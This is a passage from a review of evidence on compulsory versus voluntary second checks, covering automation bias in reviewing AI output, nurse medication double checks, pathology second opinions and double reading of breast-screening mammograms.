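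None of these experiments randomised people to required or voluntary review of the same AI output. Researchers could adapt the message simulation fairly easily by requiring half of the doctors to check the facts in every draft against the patient's record and letting the other half decide which drafts to check.

### Two people inspecting the same images

Some rules add a second person instead of asking one person to check more carefully. Cymek tested whether sharing the work makes people try less hard. Her participants, mostly students rather than radiologists, searched simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden among similar-looking Fs. The images were blurred, and participants used the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time, which let her record how much of each image they inspected and for how long. Ten percent of the 320 images contained an E. A coloured frame put participants under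 mild time pressure, but they could search for as long as they liked.

In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Neither inspector could see the other's marks. There was no sign of social loafing, as people in pairs searched for about as long as people working alone and covered about as much of each image. People working alone found 40 percent of the targets, while pairs found 71 percent. Two people working independently would be expected to find just under two thirds between them. Pairs also made more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over the whole experiment compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

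In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that they thought their partner had made. Cymek had scripted the marks to imitate a highly reliable partner. She marked every target in the first three quarters of the experiment and none of the nine in the last quarter, as if the partner had become tired or distracted. Those nine unmarked targets are the planted errors.

| Inspector | Seconds per image | Targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | False alarms in the whole experiment |
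|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First in a pair | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second in a pair, sees marks | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

The second inspectors searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. They also found almost as many of the unmarked targets as people working alone. By Cymek's definition, which compares team members with solo workers, this is not social loafing. But the groups were small, and she planned the sample to detect large differences, so a moderate loss of effort could have gone unnoticed.

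Pairs again found far more targets than individuals, but the comparison slightly favors pairs. Cymek calculated the pair's score by combining the targets that first inspectors found with those found by second inspectors who had never seen those first inspectors' marks. The second inspectors might have searched differently if they had seen a real partner's marks on some of the targets. Pairs also spent about twice as much time on each image, and the experiments can't show whether one person who searched for 16 seconds would have done as well.

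The first inspectors knew that somebody would see their marks, and they searched longer than people working alone, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. This fits the idea that accountability increases effort. Dratsch similarly suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that automation bias may decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions.

Participants' reports of their effort were a poor guide to what they did. In the second experiment, all groups gave themselves an average of 5.9 out of 7 for maximum effort, even though the second inspectors searched each image for almost two seconds less than the first. The second inspectors were somewhat less likely to say that they had worked as hard as they would have alone, but the difference was just short of statistically significant.

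Earlier studies that Cymek reviews found clearer losses. In a simulated chemical plant where participants had other tasks at the same time, second inspectors checked much less when they could see a highly reliable partner's ratings, but not when the ratings were hidden. In a study of document checking, the second person spent less time and missed more errors if the first checker had been highly reliable, but not if the first had been less reliable. Busy reviewers and first readers that are usually right are also common when clinicians check AI.

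Cymek also cites studies in which two people monitored a machine at the same time. In two aviation experiments, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. In simulations of automated chemical production, people cross-checked fewer automated decisions when they had a partner, and in one of those studies pairs did not check significantly more than one person alone. These tasks were not medical, but the results suggest that a second person checking a machine sometimes helps very little.

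Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This gives some reason to apply findings about primed checks between colleagues to checks of AI output, at least when the advice looks the same.

### Answering before seeing the AI

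If seeing the AI's answer first lowers the catch rate, a rule could require reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, used this order with ten radiology residents in Romania. The residents graded mammograms of 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw each case again with the AI's output and their original grade, which they could keep or change.

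The residents kept the grade they had committed to before seeing the AI's result in 90 percent of the 2,230 readings. Of the 216 grades they changed, 131 moved closer to the grade two experts had agreed on and 80 moved further away. Committing to a grade first therefore did not stop the residents from making some grades worse after seeing the AI's result. Most changes followed the AI. When it reported nothing suspicious, 67 of 79 changes were downward, and when it reported high suspicion, 63 of 66 were upward.

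Residents changed their confidence more often than their grades, raising it in 372 readings and lowering it in 57. In 325 readings they changed only their confidence, and in 271 of these they said they trusted the AI over their initial judgement. They changed 27 percent of their grades when their initial confidence was 2 out of 5, compared with 3.6 percent when it was 5. Changing grades more often when unsure is sensible if the AI is right, but it makes uncertain residents the most likely to be misled when the AI is wrong.

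The study can't show whether answering first protects people from automation bias. Cîrlig and colleagues planted no errors and had no group that saw the AI from the start and no group that reread the cases without AI. Their reference standard was also expert opinion, not confirmed cancer. The high share of unchanged grades might mean that the residents were committed to their first answers, or that the AI usually gave them no reason to change.

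If a hospital that requires independent checks had reviewers record their own answers first, the time stamp would show that they had answered before the AI's output appeared, which an ordinary signature doesn't. A hurried reviewer could still enter a careless first answer and then copy the AI's. To find out whether answering first raises the catch rate, researchers would need to give the same planted errors to two randomly assigned groups, one that answers first and one that sees the AI's answer from the beginning.

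## Hospital comparisons of compulsory and optional second checks

The closest comparison of required and voluntary checks in a working hospital involves nurses checking one another's work, not people checking AI. Westbrook's team studied nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney, who had to ask a colleague to double-check most medicines before giving them but could choose whether to do so for the rest. Westbrook (2026) cites the study in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* to argue that nurses should decide when a second check is worthwhile.

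### What the nurses in Sydney did

Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers noted whether a second nurse checked each dose and whether the first nurse said anything that might influence the second nurse's answer. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared it with the child's medication chart. Any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except giving the medicine at the wrong time. This broad definition helps explain the high error rates.

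| | Check required | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses that got a full double check | 93.5% | 26.4% |
| Doses that got an independent double check | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 double-checked doses | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 other doses | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The odds ratio divides the odds of an error in double-checked doses by the odds in other doses, adjusted for 13 characteristics of the nurses, patients and circumstances. A value below 1 means fewer errors with a double check. When the check was required, the confidence interval included 1, so the researchers found no significant link between checking and errors. When it was optional, double-checked doses had significantly fewer errors, and those errors were less likely to be serious.

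Almost every dose covered by the rule got a second check, but the check was primed for 92.5 percent of covered doses and independent for only 1.0 percent. Unclear wording was not the cause, since the hospital's policy barred nurses from sharing details before or during the check and included step-by-step instructions and a flow chart.

Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time spent looking for her. Across the hospital, required checks took about 133 nursing hours a day.

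### Whether the voluntary checks worked better

These results suggest that double checks work when nurses choose them and fail when a rule demands them. But one result can be statistically significant and another not, even though the two don't differ significantly from each other. The published intervals are enough to test this:

- On the logarithmic scale, the odds ratios are −0.117 for required checks and −0.342 for optional ones, a gap of about 0.226.
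- A 95 percent interval is 3.92 standard errors wide on that scale, which gives standard errors of 0.159 and 0.144.
- The standard error of the gap is √(0.159² + 0.144²), or 0.214.
- Dividing 0.226 by 0.214 gives a z value of about 1.05, well short of the 1.96 needed for significance.

If required and optional checks were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 29 percent of the time. The calculation treats the two groups as independent, which is only roughly true because the same nurses gave both kinds of dose.

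The result for required checks is also imprecise. Nurses followed the rule so often that only 231 doses without a full check were available for comparison. The interval extends down to 0.65, so required checks could have reduced errors by as much as the optional ones appeared to.

A larger problem is that each odds ratio compares checked with unchecked doses under one arrangement, so neither compares compulsory with optional checks. The medicines also differed between the two arrangements. Nurses had a choice mainly for lower-risk products such as creams, vitamins, oral antibiotics and inhaled drugs. Errors occurred in these at a rate of 34.7 per 100 doses, compared with 71.6 for medicines that required a check.

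Nurses also chose which doses to check. They were more likely to ask for a double check if they had less than two years' experience, were not multitasking, were working after 6 p.m. or were using a paper chart. The researchers adjusted for these factors but could not adjust for how worried or careful a nurse was. Careful nurses might ask for more checks and make fewer errors, which would make checking look more effective than it was. Checking would look less effective than it was if nurses asked for it only when a dose worried them.

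Independent checking can't explain the better result, since only seven of the 416 optional checks were independent. A more plausible reason is that a nurse who asks for help often has a particular doubt. Most of the difference came from wrong doses, which occurred in 17.3 per 100 double-checked doses and 29.0 per 100 doses that weren't double-checked. But some nurses may have asked for a check out of habit, or because they were preparing several medicines together and had them all checked.

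Even if the checks caused the whole difference, they prevented few errors overall. At eight fewer errors per 100 doses, checking 416 doses would have prevented about 33 errors, or about 6 percent of the roughly 583 that nurses would have made in the optional group without any checks. If nurses had checked all 1,577 doses equally well, they would have prevented about 126.

### Independent checks in simulations

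Westbrook's team could not tell whether independent checking helps, because nurses on the wards so rarely did it. The team therefore ran a randomised simulation trial, published in March 2026, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 two-hour sessions, two nurses gave sets of medicines that contained planted errors. They used single checks for some sets and independent double checks for others, in random order. The 1,160 doses provided 640 chances to find an error.

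The last column of this table uses the theory section's formula for two independent reviewers, assuming that both nurses are equally good and that neither tries less hard when working in a pair.

| Nurses | Errors found with a single check | Errors found with an independent double check | Expected if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
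| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

After adjustment, nurses found 11 percent more errors with independent double checks (95% interval 1 to 21 percent). The gain was confined to experienced nurses, who found 26 percent more errors with a double check and came close to the theoretical figure. Nurses with less than five years' experience showed no significant change. Repeating the earlier test on these two subgroups gives a z value of about 2.7, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between them than for the difference between the two odds ratios in Sydney.

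The trial also showed signs of social loafing, especially among less experienced nurses, who found 26 percent more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair. Westbrook's article emphasises this part of the trial and reports that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. That figure compares nurses' solo work with their own work as first checkers and leaves out errors their partners caught, so it doesn't contradict the main result. Pairs found more errors overall, and the pair's total matters more for the patient.

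This trial assigned every check, so it did not test voluntary checks. It shows what a required check can achieve when nurses carry it out as written, which took about five extra minutes for each set of medicines. But most nurses in the trial reported that independent double checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

The simulation trial also makes the Sydney result harder to interpret. Newer nurses were more likely to choose a double check in Sydney, but those in the simulation gained nothing even from independent checks. The voluntary checks in Sydney may have prevented fewer errors than the odds ratio suggests. Alternatively, asking a colleague about a specific worry may help a new nurse more than going through a full checking procedure together.

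*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) also found that double checks help but miss many errors. The researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks in a simulated case. The case had two planted errors, a wrong vial and a wrong dose for the patient's weight. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs identified errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs.

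Some double checks in that trial made matters worse: when a nurse voiced a concern, her partner sometimes wrongly reassured her or hurried her along. Four of the pairs assigned to single checks double-checked anyway, so removing a requirement does not necessarily stop people from checking.

### An intensive care unit that dropped the requirement

*Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) examines what happened when a 24-bed children's unit in the United States stopped requiring double checks of high-risk medicines. Nurses could still ask a colleague to check when they had a question, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don’t Do It Again* (2024). The unit therefore moved from required to voluntary checks of the same kinds of medicine, a change the Sydney study could not examine.

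The hospital had already run four projects to make nurses follow the double-checking procedure more closely, but none reduced medication errors. The Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021) describes how research on human factors, the study of how people interact with their tools and surroundings, then helped the team understand why nurses found the procedure so hard to follow and why it brought so little benefit.

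Under the old rule, the hospital's software locked a nurse's computer when she scanned a high-risk medicine and unlocked it only after a colleague signed. Finding a colleague took 7.5 minutes on average and as long as 32 minutes. Patient Safety Solutions points out that the delay and the locked computer could have contributed to errors.

Konwinski and colleagues analysed 37,968 doses given to 4,417 patients over 40 months. Dropping the requirement for a double check did not significantly change the rate of reported medication errors, the length of hospital stays or the number of deaths. A double check took 9.7 minutes on average, compared with 1.94 minutes for a single check. The share of nurses who favoured single checks rose from 59 to 94 percent.

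These results give some reassurance that the change caused no obvious harm, but they are weak evidence of how many errors the checks caught. Reports include only errors that somebody notices and records. A second nurse might notice an error, so removing that check could reduce reports even if more errors reached patients. Deaths and lengths of stay depend on many things besides medication errors, and other changes over the 40 months could have hidden an effect.

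The unit's technology also left less for a second nurse to catch. Barcode scanning checks the medicine and patient against the order, and Patient Safety Solutions suspects that computers did most of the dose calculations. Removing double checks might have a different effect on a ward without these tools.

A cancer centre in Singapore also switched from double to single checks, after its double check had become what staff called a "ritualistic chant" and an attempt to make the two checks independent again had failed. Reported errors fell from between six and eight a year to four. Those numbers are too small, and too dependent on reporting, to show that single checks were as safe.

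*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospitals, links double-checking only high-alert drugs (those most dangerous when misused) to better error detection than double-checking every drug during preparation. But a unit that reports more errors may be noticing more of them or making more of them, and it is hard to tell which from a survey.

An English study should provide better evidence because it will count errors by watching nurses. In *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) plan to make single checks the default in six clinical services at three hospital trusts. The services will remove the second signature from their electronic systems. New and temporary nurses will be encouraged to discuss a specific difficulty, such as a complex calculation, with a colleague, but they will still do the check themselves.

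The study's entry in the trial registry ISRCTN (2026) lists its main measure as errors observed before and after the change in medicines that previously required a double check. The study is due to run until April 2028. It has no randomised comparison group and is designed mainly to test whether the change is practical, but the researchers intend it to lead to a randomised trial.

### The case for keeping a few required checks

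Reviews of research on double-checking medicines have found little good evidence on whether it reduces errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) covers 13 studies and rates three of them as good. One of the three linked double checks to significantly fewer errors, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 examined whether double checks reduced harm to patients.

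In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation, disputes the review's conclusion. It says that all seven studies that compared error rates, including two good ones, found fewer errors with double checks. The two seem to disagree partly because the review looked for statistically significant reductions, while the institute also counted smaller ones that could be due to chance. Several of the studies were too small to detect a modest benefit, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

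The institute advises hospitals to reserve independent double checks for a few of the most dangerous medicines and tasks, and it opposes requiring them for all high-alert drugs or all children. It argues that nurses with fewer checks to make will have time to do each one properly. It also recommends that, before relying on a second person, hospitals use barcode scanning and computer alerts that block unsafe orders.

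This proposal is largely untested. Only two of the 13 studies in the 2019 review examined double checks limited to selected high-risk medicines. The Sydney results do not refute the proposal, because the rule there covered 69 percent of doses and nurses almost never checked independently. The gains among experienced nurses in the 2026 trial support it, but nobody has shown that nurses on a real ward would check independently if fewer medicines required a double check.

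Some errors also raise no suspicion until the drug has been given. Patient Safety Solutions describes a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10. The barcode system confirmed the patient, drug and dose because they matched the order. The nurse gave the injection and only afterwards doubted the amount. A voluntary check would have depended on her doubting it sooner. A required check might have caught the error, but only if the second nurse asked whether the dose made sense as well as whether it matched the screen.

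English hospitals have gone much further than the institute recommends. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, examined the policies of 82 hospital trusts. All required double checks for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, and more than three quarters required them for intravenous medicines, medicines given to children and complex calculations. Only 52 policies required the checks to be independent, and 21 explained how to make them independent or why it matters.

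Halligan and colleagues suggest that the lists may have grown after individual accidents. If a nurse makes a mistake with an intravenous fluid, for example, the hospital may add all such fluids to its list. Four of the 82 policies required nurses to get a double check whenever a medicine was unfamiliar to them. That rule combines compulsory and optional checking, since the check is required but the nurse has to recognise when she needs one.

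Double checks of controlled drugs also help prevent theft and misuse, so error rates are not the only reason to keep requiring them. According to ECRI's *Independent Double Checks*, which reproduces the institute's advice, many practitioners think the check is mainly a way to share responsibility for the medicine. Sharing responsibility may comfort a nurse, but it also encourages social loafing, where people put in less effort because someone else is doing the same task.

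*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* similarly recommends requiring double checks only in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff and time to do them. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague among the main reasons nurses skip checks. Requiring fewer checks would ease all three problems, but someone must still decide which situations require one.

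### Second opinions in pathology

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, sometimes ask a colleague for a second opinion. Many laboratories also require one for certain diagnoses. Researchers can apply different rules for second opinions to the same set of diagnoses and see which errors each rule would have corrected.

Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, compared compulsory and optional second opinions on breast biopsies. Each of 115 pathologists examined 60 of 240 samples and recorded a diagnosis, how difficult the case was, whether they would want a second opinion and whether their laboratory would require one. Three experts had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each sample.

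The researchers then combined these independent diagnoses by computer. If two pathologists disagreed, they added a third pathologist's diagnosis and used the majority diagnosis, or the middle one if all three differed. Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, used the same method for moles and melanomas, with 187 pathologists.

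| When a second pathologist reads the case | Wrong diagnoses, breast | Wrong diagnoses, skin |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24.7% | 47.9% |
| Always | 18.1% | 44.8% |
| When the first pathologist wants it or a policy requires it | 19.2% | 45.3% |
| Only when the first diagnosis is invasive cancer | 23.9% | 48.5% |

Second opinions on every case produced the fewest errors in both experiments. Getting them only when pathologists wanted them or policy required them achieved most of that improvement, 5.5 of 6.6 percentage points in breast pathology and 2.6 of 3.1 in skin pathology. In the skin experiment, second opinions only when pathologists wanted them lowered the error rate to 45.5 percent. Pathologists wanted them for 43 percent of their diagnoses, so fewer than half as many second opinions gave about three quarters of the improvement from reviewing every case.

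Pathologists' doubts were a useful but incomplete guide to where the errors were. In the breast experiment, cases that the first pathologist considered clear had fewer errors than those she considered difficult or borderline. A second opinion still reduced errors in the clear cases, but by less than in the others.

Rules that require a second opinion after a diagnosis of invasive cancer performed poorly. These rules are common in American breast pathology, but single pathologists in the experiment misdiagnosed only 3.9 percent of invasive breast cancers, compared with 52.2 percent of samples with atypia, an abnormal growth of cells that is not cancer but can be hard to tell from it. Pathologists wanted a second opinion on about two thirds of the samples they thought showed atypia, so their own judgement was a better guide than the usual laboratory rule.

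The skin results show how a rule that requires second opinions only for certain diagnoses can fail. When only diagnoses of invasive melanoma got a second opinion, the share of diagnoses that were too serious fell from 6.3 to 3.8 percent, but the share that were not serious enough rose from 41.6 to 44.7 percent. Melanomas that the first pathologist had called harmless never got a second opinion, and when a melanoma did get one, the other pathologists sometimes outvoted a correct diagnosis.

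Limiting second opinions to certain initial diagnoses can still be worthwhile if overtreatment is the main concern. *Second opinion strategies in breast pathology* (2018) applied the breast results to the mix of biopsies expected across the United States, where difficult cases are less common than in the experiment. Correct diagnoses rose from 92.2 percent without second opinions to 95.1 percent with a second opinion on every biopsy. But overtreatment fell the most, from 4.7 to 1.8 percent, when only initial diagnoses of atypia, invasive cancer or ductal carcinoma in situ (an early cancer confined to the milk ducts) received a second opinion. The projected cost of care was also lowest under this rule.

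These simulations test how well each rule selects cases, but not whether the rule changes how carefully people work. They reused the same independent diagnoses under every strategy, so they could not capture a pathologist becoming bored, hurried or too trusting of her colleague when a second opinion is required. Such changes would shrink the advantage of checking every case. In the breast experiment, an increase of about one percentage point in the final error rate would eliminate that advantage.

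The simulations may also make voluntary checking look more effective than it is, because requesting a second opinion did not delay a report or interrupt a colleague. Pathologists would probably ask less often if it did. In the simulations, they wanted a second opinion for 35 percent of the breast diagnoses, and 71 percent of those requests went beyond what their laboratories required. Elmore and colleagues cite a survey in which American laboratories gave a second review to only 6.6 percent of all tissue cases before issuing a report, though the figures are not directly comparable because the survey included many easier cases.

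Voluntary second opinions in pathology may be independent more often than double checks on hospital wards. About half of the pathologists said they usually hide their own diagnosis from the colleague they consult. The pathologists' experience also matters. Those who read at least ten breast biopsies a week misdiagnosed 21.5 percent of samples when working alone and 14.3 percent when colleagues with similar workloads gave second opinions on every case.

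## Screening records: what compulsory double reading by two people adds

Breast-screening records give some evidence of how people behave when a rule sends every case to a second person, which the pathology simulations could not show. Two people read every mammogram as part of their ordinary work, so the findings concern checks of human readings, not of AI output.

### How English centres read a mammogram

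England invites women for breast screening from age 50 until they turn 71. The first reader examines the images and records whether to recall the woman or return her to routine screening. A second reader then does the same, and any disagreement goes to arbitration. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial at 46 English centres. Of these, 13 sent disagreements to a third reader and 33 sent them to a group. Some centres also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall.

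Readers can be radiologists, other doctors who specialise in breast disease, or radiographers with advanced training. They train at approved centres and must read at least 5,000 cases a year. *Guidance on reporting breast images from home* recommends that services audit this figure. Readers also take part in an outside test scheme, such as PERFORMS. Under the *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, each reader's yearly appraisal covers their recall rate, cancer detection rate and rate of "discrepant" cancers, on which the two readers disagreed. When a woman develops an interval cancer, the service must carry out a review.

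Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) recommends that arbitrators have more than two years' experience in breast screening and work in the clinics where recalled women have further tests. It points out that an arbitrator cannot increase the sensitivity of screening. Arbitrators see only cases that at least one reader has flagged, so they can remove needless recalls but cannot find a cancer that both readers missed.

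Screening programmes in the United States rarely include double reading, according to NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*. American readers must read at least 480 cases, compared with 5,000 in Europe, according to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (Cheung, Press and colleagues, 2021). Massachusetts General Hospital tried a lighter form of double reading, in which a second radiologist looked quickly through each case for anything the first had missed. This method found 2.5 percent more cancers, according to a Diagnostic Imaging report of a conference talk on mammograms taken between 1995 and 2004.

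### What the second reader found

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of routine records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. Screening found 7,055 cancers. The second reader alone detected 627 of them (8.89 percent), or one extra cancer for about every 1,280 second readings.

First readers wanted to recall 4.76 percent of the women. If the centres had recalled everyone whom either reader flagged, the rate would have risen to 6.19 percent, but arbitration cut it to 4.08 percent. The centres therefore recalled about 5,400 fewer women than if they had followed the first readers alone.

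A second reading can both find more cancers and reduce recalls. *Improving ACRs*, the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's guide to abnormal call rates, explains that the effect depends on which cases the second reader sees. Rereading only normal results tends to raise recalls because the second reader spots further abnormalities, while rereading only suspicious results tends to lower them because the second reader judges some abnormalities to be harmless. Second readers in England reread both kinds, so arbitration can add a woman whom only the second reader flagged to the recall list, or remove one whom only the first reader flagged.

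These comparisons assume that first readers would have made the same decisions if they had worked alone. Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening* quotes the researchers' warning that they might not have. First readers may search less hard when they know a colleague will examine the same images. If so, they would have found some of the 627 cancers had they been working alone. They may also recall more women because arbitration will remove the doubtful cases, which would exaggerate the drop in recalls.

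Some of the gain may also come from the second reader's skill. Cooper's team had a larger set of records from the same trial, including 382,490 women whose second reader could not see the first decision. Screening found 3,355 cancers in these women, of which first readers detected 3,066 and second readers 3,226. Second readers therefore detected 289 cancers that first readers missed, or 8.6 percent of the total, while first readers detected only 129 that second readers missed, or 3.8 percent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that senior readers may read second more often. In a Dutch study of eight radiologists, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, the two who specialised in breast imaging found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader detected.

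### Whether the first reader would have asked for help

All 627 extra cancers were on mammograms that the first reader had passed. Under a voluntary arrangement, a second person would have seen those images only if the first reader had felt unsure and asked. English readers record their decision but not how unsure they were, so the English figures can't show how often they would have asked.

In Norway, two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and they discuss every case to which either gives a 2 or more. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, examined the records of 487,118 women. Of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, 697, or 23 percent, had received a score of 1 from one of the two radiologists, who could have recorded slight doubt by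 choosing 2 ("probably benign"). A radiologist who sought a second opinion only when unsure would probably not have sought one for these women.

This favours a required check. However, a score of 2 automatically sends a case for discussion, so some radiologists may have avoided a meeting by giving a 1 to cases they had slight doubts about. They might have voiced those doubts if asking for help had been quicker.

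### Whether the extra cancers matter

Finding more cancers does not necessarily help women. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and a woman who has surgery for one of these has been *overdiagnosed*. In England, the cancers that only the second reader found seem more likely to be of this kind. Ductal carcinoma in situ made up 30.5 percent of them, compared with 22.0 percent of the other cancers. The invasive ones were smaller on average (14.2 millimetres across, against 16.7), were of lower grade (less aggressive in appearance under the microscope) and had spread to fewer lymph nodes.

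Screening is meant to find cancers while they are small, and the English programme expects 55 percent of the invasive cancers it detects to measure less than 15 millimetres. About 70 percent of the extra cancers were invasive, and 14.9 percent of those were grade 3, the most aggressive, compared with 20.9 percent of the invasive cancers that first readers found. At a hospital trust in Swindon, Kimura, Hobson and colleagues (2024), in *Single reader cancers*, reviewed 132 cancers that only one reader had flagged. Three quarters were invasive, and 28 percent of those were grade 3.

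The number of interval cancers, which appear between screens, is a better test than tumour size of whether second readers find harmful tumours, because finding only harmless ones would not reduce it. The European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer pooled three studies and estimated 172 interval cancers per 100,000 mammograms with double reading and 220 with single reading, a reduction of 22 percent (95% interval 5 to 36 percent). The studies date from the film mammography era and followed women for different lengths of time, but they suggest that at least some of the extra cancers would soon have caused symptoms.

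Of the 911 interval cancers in the Norwegian records, 117 were in women whose cases the radiologists had discussed and then dismissed. In 97 of those 117 cases, only one radiologist had been suspicious. The 117 cancers had a median diameter of 20 millimetres, and 42 percent of those with lymph node results had spread to the nodes. Interval cancers are by nature faster-growing, and some may have grown away from the spot that had worried the radiologist. Still, a suspicion that only one radiologist holds can concern a dangerous tumour. Dismissing cases after discussion can therefore miss cancers, although the Norwegian meetings spared about 30,000 women a recall, and only 0.4 percent of them had an interval cancer within two years.

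The European panel conditionally recommends double reading, based on moderate-certainty evidence from older studies. Per 100,000 mammograms, the panel expects double reading to find 37 more cancers and lead to 482 more recalls, though the data are also compatible with no increase in recalls. Of its 20 voting members, ten called the benefits small, nine called them moderate and one abstained. The panel had no estimate of the effect on deaths from breast cancer.

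The panel also noted that double reading helped more when readers were less experienced. When both readers examined at least 5,000 mammograms a year, double reading increased recalls and false alarms. The English records don't fit this pattern, because recalls fell even though readers there examine that many mammograms.

These figures don't show how many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. The Health Research Authority's *Second film-readers and Test threshold relaxation in Breast Screening* describes a further study of English records in which Taylor-Phillips planned to estimate that number.

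### A Dutch region without arbitration

Between 2013 and 2015, 13 radiologists in the south of the Netherlands double-read 99,013 mammograms without seeing each other's decisions. First readers found 616 cancers and second readers found 82 more. The region recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged, without arbitration, so a second reading could only add recalls. Second readers flagged another 612 women, and 530 of them did not have cancer.

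| Per 10,000 women screened | England | Southern Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first reader | 476 | 296 |
| Flagged by either reader | 619 | 358 |
| Recalled in the end | 408 | 358 |
| Cancers found by the first reader | 80 | 62 |
| Cancers added by the second reader | 8 | 8 |

Second readers found about eight more cancers per 10,000 women in both England and the Netherlands. They caused more false alarms in the Netherlands because nobody there reviewed cases on which the two readers disagreed. Dutch second readers were more selective, though, flagging seven or eight additional women for every extra cancer, compared with about 18 in England. Without arbitration of such cases, England would have had far more false alarms than the Netherlands.

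The two programmes differ in other ways, including how often they screen women and how readily first readers recall them, so the table does not isolate the effect of arbitration. The English figures are better evidence because they give the recall rate for the same women before and after arbitration.

### When the second reader can see the first decision

English centres differ in whether they hide the first reader's decision from the second reader. The first reader chooses whether the software hides it, and the second reader can change that setting. Even when it is hidden, the second reader could look in the paper notes, but would rarely have time.

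Cooper's team compared second readers' decisions when they could and could not see the first reader's decision, using data from 1,119,191 women at 43 centres and a statistical model that allowed for differences between readers and centres. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader agreed in 74.7 percent of cases if the first decision was visible and 69.8 percent if it was hidden. When the first reader did not recall her, the second reader recalled her in 2.3 percent of cases either way.

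So the second readers seem to have copied some recalls, but there is no sign that they copied decisions to pass a woman as normal. One possible reason is that a recall is much more informative than a pass. First readers pass about 95 percent of women, so a pass adds little information. About 15 percent of the women they flagged had a cancer that screening found, compared with fewer than 1 percent of all the women, so a second reader has some reason to take a recall seriously.

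If the second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, the case doesn't go to arbitration, so a healthy woman is more likely to have needless tests. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96 percent of women when the first reader's decision was hidden and 4.16 percent when it was visible. Of the women recalled, 22.1 and 20.6 percent respectively had cancer. Screening found cancer in 0.88 percent of all women when decisions were hidden and 0.86 percent when they were visible, a difference that could be due to chance.

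Cooper's counts also make it possible to estimate the second readers' catch rate, meaning the share of the first readers' missed cancers that they found:

| | First decision hidden | First decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening or within three years | 4,123 | 7,737 |
| Found at screening by the first reader | 3,066 | 5,717 |
| Remaining cancers | 1,057 | 2,020 |
| Remaining cancers that the second reader found | 289 (27%) | 584 (29%) |

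By this measure, hiding the first decision did not raise the catch rate. The true rate is probably higher in both columns, because many interval cancers were not yet visible at screening. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists who knew about the later cancer could see it on 20 to 25 percent of the earlier mammograms. If that also held in England, second readers found between 61 and 66 percent of the visible cancers that first readers had missed.

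The two readers still tended to miss the same cancers when neither saw the other's decision. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed 401,682 women from the same trial whose readers worked this way. Among women who had a cancer diagnosis by the end of their next screen, second readers flagged 92.5 percent of those the first reader had flagged, but only 12.5 percent of those the first reader had passed. If the misses had been unrelated, both figures would have been about 54 percent. Some of the gap arises because cancers diagnosed three years later were invisible at the time, and faint tumours probably account for the rest.

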